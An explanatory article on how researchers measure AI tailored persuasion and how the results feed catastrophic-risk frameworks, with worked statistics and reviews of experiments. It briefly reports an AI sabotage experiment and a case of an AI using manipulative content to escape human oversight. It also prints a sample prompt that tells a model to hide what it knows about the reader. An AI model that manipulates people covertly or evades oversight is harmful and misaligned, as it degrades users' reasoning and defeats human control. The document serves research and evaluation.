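# Measuring whether AI systems can tailor persuasion to individuals, and how the results enter catastrophic-risk assessment

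## What tailored persuasion is and why AI developers test for it

Tailored persuasion uses an argument fitted to a particular person to try to change what that person believes or does. Suppose a campaign wants a voter whose main worry is her rent to support tighter limits on immigration, and it uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write the case. Without information about her, the model will write a generic argument, perhaps about border security or pressure on public services. If the campaign includes her worry about rent in its instructions, the model can write that new arrivals compete with her for the same flats. A campaign on the other side could use the same worry to argue that immigrants build the houses that would bring her rent down.

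AI developers, university researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute all run experiments to measure how well tailored persuasion works. Immigration is a common topic, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports one experiment on it. Most of the disagreement over the results is about two questions. The first is how much more the rent version moves the voter than the same model's generic version would, since a model can be quite persuasive without tailoring anything. The second is whether a shift of a few points on a survey, with or without tailoring, is evidence about catastrophic risk, which developers gave as their reason for running many of these tests.

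### Three forms of tailoring

The word "tailored" comes partly from health research. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* quotes a standard definition by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman, in which tailored information is "intended to reach one specific person" and is based on an assessment of that person. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* uses "targeting" to mean aiming at a subgroup whose members share some characteristic. Political researchers often call both microtargeting or personalisation, which hides differences in what each requires a campaign to do.

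The cheapest option is to choose among ready-made messages by group, as when a campaign that already has a handful of ads shows renters the one about housing. MIT News' *Study* describes a 2022 test of this approach by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues. They tested video ads about a US immigration bill and about universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, trained a machine-learning model on the results, and used it to pick ads for over 5,000 new participants. Matching on a single attribute, such as party, could make the ads 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that did best overall. Matching on several attributes added no further benefit, and the size of the benefit varied a lot between the two policies.

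A model can go further and write a new message for a person's profile, a list of attributes such as age, party and personality scores. The evidence is mixed on whether these messages persuade better than generic ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 participants that ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no such advantage when GPT-4 messages written for accurate profiles were compared with the best untargeted message.

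A model can also adapt its arguments during a conversation. When the voter replies that her rent went up because an investment fund bought the building, the model drops the argument about competition for flats and tries something else. It needs no profile in advance because her replies provide the information. This makes experiments somewhat harder to interpret. A chatbot that starts with no data about a person will usually pick some up within a few turns, so the "untailored" arm of a conversational study probably always includes some tailoring.

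Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that older microtargeting was limited because someone had to profile the targets and write a message for each type of person, and the targets could not reply. Language models ease all of these limits, and they can even infer personal attributes from traces such as Facebook likes or Reddit posts. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) add in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that persuasion can advance over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews the vast majority of these conversations.

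### Persuasion and manipulation

The voter in the rent example may not have been wronged. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. Their definition includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means instilling a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's emotions to get them to do something can be another, even without any false statements.

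If the model gives the voter honest evidence about migration and rents in her city, that is rational persuasion, even if the evidence is closely tailored to her. If it invents a figure, or tells her she will be homeless by spring unless she votes the right way, it is manipulating her. Tailoring can be part of either. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in it and give the example of someone with a history of burnout, who benefits from hearing reasons for a break that reflect that history. But tailoring can also make manipulation more effective. Fearmongering, for example, works better on a person the manipulator knows to be anxious.

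They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason for herself. On many accounts, manipulation causes some process harm even when it fails to change her mind. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Even perfectly rational persuasion can cause it, as when good diet advice leads to an eating disorder.

Manipulation and legitimate persuasion are much harder to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid health research and shame the client about their body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This is a problem for measurement as well as ethics, because a survey can show that the voter moved six points towards the campaign's position, but not whether she was manipulated or legitimately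 persuaded. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though the study is about manipulation.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model is capable of from its propensity to do it. One model might be very good at manipulating people but rarely do so unless a user demands it, while another might guilt-trip people unprompted but do it badly. For persuasion, capability means efficacy, or how much a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and propensity means how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. In Google DeepMind's tests, the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

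Work on catastrophic risk tends to focus on what models are capable of. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. Good behaviour by default offers little reassurance if users can ask the model to behave differently.

### Why persuasion sits beside weapons and cyberattacks

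In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to track catastrophic risks from its models. The announcement listed "individualized persuasion" first, ahead of cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. That December, the head of the team told a US Senate forum that individualized persuasion was one of four priority areas (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, and roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, with scenarios of radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. This is decent evidence of how widely people shared the worry, but because the contest asked for frightening scenarios, it is rather weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

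A few months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes had already included "persuasion and manipulation" in a table of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. They count a risk as extreme if it involves damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Persuasion qualifies mainly under the second part of that standard, whose examples range from war between states to a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. Such erosion is harder to measure than deaths from bioweapons, because there is no agreed unit for it and no agreed amount that would count as a catastrophe.

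The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) graded the danger from persuasion on four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI's reasoning was largely about cost. It observed that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, as with one-to-one canvassing or a highly polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill almost for free. On this argument, a model that only matched a competent canvasser would still matter if it were available a million times over. The argument would also hold for generic messages, but individual attention is what used to be expensive, which is presumably why OpenAI included the word "individualized".

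Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version, still groups harmful manipulation with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a misuse risk.

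### How it could lead to severe harm

Most people think first of tailored persuasion being used to sway elections. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small effects from matching the style of a political ad to the reader's personality. In a simulation, the matching persuaded an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 who saw the ads, and close elections are decided by smaller margins. But this estimate is based on how persuasive people found the ads, not on how they voted. It also leaves out the other side's use of the same tool and the difficulty of reaching 100,000 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distribution often costs more than producing the content. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert AI persuasion in the field and found little effect over that period.

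Persuasive AI could shift power even if no campaign wins. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that whoever supplies the persuasive model would gain power, even if all users had equal access to it. The same study found that the AI's advantage was much smaller months later, so this probably depends on how often people keep talking to the model.

Tailoring should matter most when the targets are a few powerful decision-makers, because an adversary can learn a great deal about each one. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, that show profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*,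 have since made the archive public. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) judged that the company's active operations appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. The profiles alone do not show that anyone tried to persuade these people, or succeeded.

Politicians also consult chatbots of their own accord. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that members of Congress and their staff use them to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A biased model would reach legislators in a way few lobbyists can, though the article describes use and offers no evidence of influence. Persuasion experiments are only weak evidence about this pathway, because they mostly recruit ordinary members of the public online. An average over thousands of them is a poor guide to how one official with advisers, rivals and a reputation to protect would respond.

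The remaining pathway is inducing people to act against their own interests. At the top level of OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model could get almost anyone to act "on a belief that goes against their natural interest", which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. Much milder forms already exist. Criminals use AI-generated content to talk people into sending money or sensitive information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a sabotage experiment in which 108 participants worked from 40,000-word documents and the AI raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. The report also mentions a case in which an AI system itself uses manipulative content to escape human oversight.

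Opinion surveys may be the wrong way to measure whether AI can persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. If that holds up, knowing that a model moved a voter six points on immigration would be little help in predicting whether it could get her to hand over a password.

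### How to read the measurements

Nearly all the experiments begin with random assignment. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, with or without giving the opponent their personal details, on topics at three levels of controversy, and assigned each person to a combination at random. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the treatment. Without random assignment, the people who choose to argue politics with a chatbot might be the ones most ready to change their minds.

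A control group shows what people would have thought without the persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They measured the effect by taking the average final answer of the people a model had tried to persuade and subtracting the average for a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the treated group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. To isolate what tailoring adds, a study has to compare people who got a tailored argument with people who got a generic argument from the same model, not with people who got no argument.

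Points and percentages are easy to mix up. In the same study, telling models to pack their arguments with information produced an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a basic instruction. That gain can be correctly described as a little over 2 points or as 27%. A shift of 8 points could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot. It does not mean that 8 voters in 100 changed sides, and possibly nobody did.

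Scales differ between studies, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it.

Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, and a confidence interval gives a range for it. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the added effect of personalisation at 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so tailoring probably had some effect, but even the upper end is well under one point. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 without personal data had an estimated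 21.9% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent, but the interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. This result is compatible with no difference and also with a large one, so it does not show that GPT-4 and the humans were equally persuasive.

Those last figures are about odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 20% of the control group change sides, their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the other group's odds are 0.50, which converts back to a chance of 0.50 / 1.50, or about 33%. The share of people who switch therefore rises by 13 percentage points rather than doubling to 40%. The size of the change depends on the starting share, as the same ratio turns 2% into just under 4%, and 50% into 67%.

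The best-known number from Salvi and colleagues is an odds ratio of 1.81, with an interval from 1.26 to 2.61. The odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher when people debated GPT-4 and it had their personal details than when they debated a human who did not. If 20% of a group would have switched anyway, this odds ratio would raise the share to about 31%, and anything from 24% to 39% would fit the data. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same odds ratio written as a probability (1.812 / 2.812), not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

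## Choosing the quantity to measure

To decide whether to release a model, a developer mostly needs to know how persuasive it can be by any means, including tailoring. Whether to let the model use stored personal data depends on how much more persuasive that data would make it. One experiment can measure both quantities, but each needs its own comparison, and the results can be very different.

Take the voter who worries about her rent. An experimenter recruits many people and divides them at random into three groups. One group reads arguments that the model tailored to each reader, another reads the model's generic argument, and the control group reads nothing. Everyone then rates their support for tighter immigration limits from 0 to 100. The total effect is the tailored group's average minus the control group's average, and it has two parts:

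total effect = generic effect + added effect of tailoring

(tailored − control) = (generic − control) + (tailored − generic)

If the averages are 58 for the tailored group, 57 for the generic group and 50 for the control group, the total effect is 8 points, and tailoring contributes 1 of them. A researcher who ran only the tailored and control groups could easily credit all 8 points to tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* included a generic message and found that almost every kind of AI persuasion moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to the control group, but it found no evidence that tailored messages did better than the generic one.

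The added effect can also be negative, for example if the model uses a profile to write something stereotyped. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts estimated an effect of 4.83 points for GPT-4's accurately tailored messages and 6.20 points for its generic ones. The added effect was therefore −1.37 points, though chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

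### What each comparison group rules out

A control group accounts for changes that would have happened without the argument, such as those caused by a news story that week or by being asked the same question twice. The measured effect depends a little on what the control group sees. If its members get a neutral description of the policy, the effect excludes what people learn just from hearing what the policy is.

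The generic group controls for the possibility that the model writes well whoever the reader is. This requires the generic and tailored conditions to differ only in what the model knows about the reader, but in practice they often differ in other ways. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 in the tailored condition that it was an expert "specializing in microtargeting techniques" and that it should hide its knowledge of the reader. The generic instructions included neither point. The difference is probably minor, but the −1.37 includes any effect it had.

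The problem is more serious in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other half it received neither. People moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, on a seven-point scale, when it had the readings. But the chatbot also asked questions less often in those conversations. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% without the readings. Perhaps a model that has been told to read someone's mood argues more assertively, whatever the readings are.

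One way to check whether tailoring works because the argument fits the person is to give the model the same instructions but somebody else's data. If fit matters, an argument written for the wrong person should be less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts included a group of readers for whom GPT-4 wrote messages using attributes they did not have.

The gap between rightly and wrongly tailored messages can overstate the added effect of tailoring, because a badly matched message can put people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants read six short charity appeals, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some fitted a roughly opposite profile, so that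 an older, religious, right-leaning man might get an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the fitted appeals raised more than the mismatched ones but not significantly more than the generic ones. Without the generic appeals for comparison, personalisation would have appeared to raise donations.

In the second experiment, with 642 people, fitted appeals did receive more of the bonus than generic ones, averaging 13.7% against 11.1%. Yet readers rated GPT-4.5's fitted and generic appeals almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Asking people how persuasive they find a message is easy, but it can miss a change in what they do. Caffier and colleagues also didn't include a group that saw no appeal, so their results show which appeals did better than others but not the total effect of an appeal.

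A comparison with human persuaders shows whether the model achieves more than a campaign could get from its own staff. It reveals little about tailoring unless the human and the model have the same information. The odds ratio of 1.81 from Salvi and colleagues compares GPT-4 with personal details against humans without them, so it reflects both a change of persuader and a change in what the persuader knows. GPT-4 without the details had an odds ratio of about 1.22 against the same humans. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.5 as the contribution of the personal details, but this figure is rough because the estimate of 1.22 was so uncertain.

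### Why tailoring has a ceiling

Tailoring can help only as far as people respond differently to different arguments. Suppose half of voters are renters and half are homeowners, and a campaign has two messages. Message A is about competition for flats and message B is about pressure on public services. The invented numbers below show how many points each message moves each group.

| Who gets what | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
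|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B for everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Best match (A for renters, B for homeowners) | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Worst match (B for renters, A for homeowners) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Either message alone has an average effect of 4 points. Giving each group the message that works better on it raises the average to 5.5, so tailoring adds 1.5 points. With these two messages and two groups, it can't add more, however much data the campaign buys. In general, the most tailoring can add is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message.

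The ceiling on the gain from tailoring is zero whenever the same message is best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. If message B moved renters 5 points and homeowners 1, renters would still be easier to persuade, but message A would beat B in both groups, so matching messages to groups would gain nothing.

A campaign also has to identify who rents and who owns. If it is right 80% of the time, it gets 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.9 points, so tailoring adds 0.9. If it guesses at random with even odds, tailoring adds nothing. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones is misleading because the gap in the table is 3 points, twice the 1.5 points that tailoring adds when the campaign identifies everyone correctly.

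There is decent reason to think the ceiling is low for political advertising. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists have consistently found that ads have small, uniform effects. If every ad moved everyone by the same amount, the ceiling would be zero. Hackenburg and Margetts cite similar research, in which persuasive messages had broadly similar effects across demographic groups.

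It isn't obvious how far this carries over to language models. A campaign choosing among finished ads can't write new ones, but a model can, and this could raise the limit on how much tailoring adds. Suppose it wrote a message C that moved renters 9 points and homeowners not at all. C would then be the best single message, averaging 4.5 points, while giving C to renters and B to homeowners would average 7, so tailoring would add 2.5 points. But a model can also cover both rents and public services in one generic message, so that each reader can respond to the part she cares about. That would raise the generic message's effect and leave less for tailoring to add.

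### What targeting added to political ads

The video-ad experiment by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, is one of the most careful attempts to measure tailored persuasion. According to MIT News, people in the first phase either received basic information about a policy or watched one of many ads about it. From this, the researchers learned roughly how well each ad worked on different kinds of people.

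They then recruited new people and simulated several campaign strategies. One group saw an ad picked at random, one saw the ad that had done best overall, and one saw an ad that a machine-learning model picked using one to four of the viewer's characteristics. A control group again got only the basic information. Using new people matters because an ad can rank first partly by luck and a machine-learning model can fit noise in its training data, and neither effect should carry over to a fresh sample.

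The result is informative about tailoring because it includes a comparison with the group that saw the best single ad. Beating a random ad is much weaker evidence. If message B in the table were weak, moving renters 4 points and homeowners 0, everyone should get message A, which averages 4 points, while picking at random averages 3. A targeting system that sent A to everyone would beat random choice by a point without distinguishing between people. For this reason, the slides for *Does Microtargeting Work?*, which tested targeting of five ads attacking Joe Biden against random allocation, separate the gain from "better allocations", which exploit differences between people, from the gain from showing the better ads more often.

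Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 617 ads that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents, and found that some persuaded more than others. If a researcher happens to choose a weak generic message, or writes the generic prompt carelessly, tailoring will look more effective than it is.

The 70% gain that Tappin and colleagues found from targeting is a percentage of the best single ad's effect, so its size in points depends on how well that ad worked. If the ad moved people 4 points, a 70% gain would add 2.8 points, and if it moved them 1 point, the gain would add 0.7. Matching on further characteristics added nothing, probably because once a campaign knows someone's party, for example, learning their age rarely changes which ad would work best on them. The benefit was smaller in a second experiment that simulated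 a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is "clearly not mind control", though it often looks like a good idea.

The 70% figure doesn't transfer directly to messages that a language model writes, because Tappin and colleagues had data from 23,000 people on what had worked. Real campaigns struggle to get similar data. Rand points out that an online shop can see whether someone bought the product, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about attitudes or votes. A language model that writes for a profile usually has no such data either, so it has to guess from the profile what will persuade the person.

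### How many people a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power"), using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

where SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The figures below are illustrative and assume a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale.

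| Effect to detect | People per group | People per group, adjusting for prior attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 153 | 55 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 392 |
| 0.6 points | 27,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.43 points | 53,000 | 19,000 |

A student project could detect a total effect of 8 points. Detecting an added effect of 0.6 points, which is about 13 times smaller, takes about 178 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

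The right-hand column shows how much it helps to ask for people's opinions before they read anything. Most of the spread in final answers comes from differences that existed at the start. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance, so the study needs only 36% as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues had such prior answers and 76,977 participants across three experiments. They needed roughly that many people to estimate an added effect of 0.43 points with any confidence.

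A study also needs fewer participants if each person takes part in several conditions, as in the headset experiment, because it can compare each person's results across conditions. But one conversation may affect the next.

### What a null result can show

Consider a study with 200 people in each of three groups, the same standard deviation of 25 points and no adjustment for prior attitudes. The margin of error for the difference between any two groups is about 4.9 points either way. If the total effect is 8 points, the study has roughly a 90% chance of detecting it. If tailoring adds 2 points, the study will miss that about seven times out of eight. The researchers will therefore most likely conclude that the model is persuasive and that they found no evidence that tailoring helps, and they would conclude much the same if tailoring added nothing.

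Such a null result is still evidence against large effects. If the estimated added effect is zero, the interval runs from −4.9 to 4.9 points, which is fairly strong evidence against tailoring that adds 6 points but almost no evidence about tailoring that adds 1. It makes sense to decide beforehand what size of added effect would matter and recruit enough people to exclude it. Excluding 3 points takes about 1,090 people per group on the assumptions above, or 392 with the adjustment, which most AI developers could easily afford.

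The null result from Hackenburg and Margetts is more informative than most. With 8,587 participants, they reported a P value of 0.226 for the difference between tailored and generic messages, meaning a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time if tailoring made no difference. Working back from this gives an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the effect added by tailoring. The experiment is therefore evidence against tailored GPT-4 messages having an advantage of even 1 point on the issues tested, but it is compatible with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues later found in conversations.

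Researchers can also get a false positive from the same data by testing tailored and generic messages separately against the control group and comparing which results are significant. Suppose that in the study with 200 people per group, tailored messages beat the control group by 6 points, which is statistically significant, and generic messages beat it by 4, which is not. These results don't show that only tailoring works, because the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 6.9. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this kind of inference among the reasons that so many small studies seem to show that one effect is larger than another.

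Small studies that do find an effect have a further problem, because only large estimates can reach significance in them. Wei and colleagues report an interval of 0.06 to 1.07 for the extra attitude change on a scale with a range of six points, which is 1 to 18 points on a 0–100 scale. With that much uncertainty, an estimate had to exceed about 8 points to be significant. If the true effect were 0.43 points, any significant estimate would be at least around 20 times too high. Heart-rate data might be more useful than a profile, but 24 people are too few to tell.

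An average can also hide the people for whom tailoring works best. If tailoring adds 5 points for one person in ten and costs half a point for everyone else, the average added effect is 0.05 points, and practically any study would report a null result. Finding those people requires estimating an interaction, which is a difference in an effect between groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that when a researcher splits a sample in half and compares the effect in each half, the uncertainty is twice as large as for the overall effect. If the difference is also half the size of the overall effect, its ratio to the uncertainty is a quarter as large, so detecting it as reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many people. For an added effect of 0.6 points, this would mean over 430,000 people per group, or about 157,000 with the adjustment for prior attitudes.

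The exam question in an earlier post of the same title (2018) describes a study with 80% power for its main effect and an interaction half that size. The study would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and any estimate that reached significance in the right direction would be at least 2.8 times too large. This is a reason for caution about the one subgroup difference Hackenburg and Margetts found, namely that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people. Another reason is that they looked at six traits, and six independent tests at the 5% level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

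## Testing single messages written for a reader's profile

The simplest test of tailoring gives each participant one short text to read. The model gets no replies to learn from, so everything it knows about the reader comes from a profile. Participants supply this at the start, either by stating facts such as their age and party or by answering a personality questionnaire. A program copies the answers into a prompt, which is the written instruction the model receives, and the model writes a message within seconds. For the voter who worries about her rent, the prompt might be:

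> The reader is a 34-year-old woman who rents a flat in a large city and votes centre-left. Her main worry is her rent. Write about 200 words to persuade her to support tighter limits on immigration. Choose the arguments and tone that will work best on her, and don't reveal that you know anything about her.

For the generic message, the program sends a prompt with no profile in it:

> Write about 200 words to persuade a reader to support tighter limits on immigration. Choose the arguments and tone that will work best.

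Some experiments also include a wrongly tailored message, which the program generates by sending the first prompt with someone else's details, such as those of a retired farmer who owns his house. Participants get one of the messages or none, at random, and then all answer the same questions about immigration limits. Everyone should fill in the profile, including people who won't get a tailored message, because answering questions about party or religion could itself shift someone's political views.

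Published experiments often leave out one of these groups. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) tailored every persuasive text and gave the control group a neutral text. That design can compare models, but it can't show what tailoring added. The study treated the value of tailoring as established, based on Salvi and colleagues' comparison between GPT-4 with personal details and humans without them.

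### Ads matched to personality

The earliest experiments used models that are now several generations old. Matz and colleagues ran seven of these experiments with GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They based most of their profiles on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompts were very simple. One asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet".

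In the first experiment, 120 people compared the two ads in each pair on an 11-point scale. The more extraverted they were, the more they leaned towards the ad written for extraverts. The same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave the same pattern, and telling some of them that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 192 people, speeches on climate action that appealed to a moral value did better with people who held it for three of the five values tested. Messages about exercise showed no significant benefit from matching.

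In the next three experiments, people saw messages one at a time and also said how much they would pay. Among 192 people, those one standard deviation more extraverted would pay about $33 more for the iPhone after seeing the ad written for extraverts. Another 196 people read the climate speeches, and those one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to a politician who used liberal arguments. But when 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one speech, matching the messages to their profiles raised their ratings of the messages without significantly changing what they would pay.

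These results are decent evidence that ChatGPT could write in a style that suits a personality trait. They are much weaker evidence that tailoring is useful, because none of these six experiments included a generic ad for comparison. They mostly show that an extravert prefers an extraverted ad to an introverted one, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because mismatched ads put people off.

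Their last experiment did include generic ads. The researchers brought back 297 earlier participants whose personalities they already knew, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike shoes, both tailored to their strongest trait. When the researchers compared only the first ad each person saw, the tailored Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point scale, and readers were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the same people rated both versions, the gaps shrank to 0.24 points and $58. For the shoes, tailoring had no significant effect on either measure.

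The generic Rome ad was a fairly weak comparison, though. Matz and colleagues told ChatGPT only to write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome. In the examples they print, the generic ad is about 70 words long and the tailored ones are roughly 95 to 120, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra detail.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested the same idea with political ads. Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky took real ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. They used GPT-3, and then ChatGPT, to rephrase each ad for people high in openness and for people low in it. For each model, about 800 people in the UK rated ten ads from 1 to 5, seeing a randomly chosen version of each. The researchers then calculated how far each ad's style was from each reader's personality.

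With ChatGPT's ads, ratings fell by about 0.03 points for every standard deviation of mismatch. With GPT-3's ads, they fell by 0.01, which chance could explain (P = 0.057). One likely reason is that GPT-3 barely tailored the ads. Across all the ads it rewrote, the two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in how well they suited open people, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the more capable model, but its prompt also asked it to make the ads slightly more persuasive to the target group, which may explain some of the improvement.

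Simchon and colleagues did not test ads rewritten without a target profile, so we can't tell from their results whether matched ads beat generic ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads.

### Political messages for a demographic profile

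*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* is a more direct test, because Hackenburg and Margetts included a generic message and measured attitudes. They first asked 8,587 participants in the United States for their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. About 64% then read a 200-word GPT-4 message tailored to between one and nine of those details, 16% read a generic message, 10% read one tailored to false details, and 10%, the control group, read nothing. Each message argued for a position on one of four issues. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for that position, compared with the control group.

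| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On digital privacy, messages written for the wrong person worked just as well as messages written for the right one, so the content of the profile apparently made no difference. It clearly mattered on NATO, where messages written for the right profile did almost 5 points better than messages written for the wrong one (P < 0.001), but they did nearly 3 points worse than the generic message. The renewable energy result is weak evidence either way, because support was already so high that no message had a detectable effect.

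Participants noticed the tailoring only slightly. Readers of tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They were also 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

### Newer experiments

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) came out in December 2025, but its tailoring test extends a short paper from 2024 and used GPT-3.5. The model wrote one-line ads for a fictional phone, aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism. 400 people in the US each rated one ad, written by either the model or a human. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among everyone else who saw it. The neuroticism ad showed no such benefit, as people high in neuroticism rated it 3.84 and the rest rated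 it 4.00.

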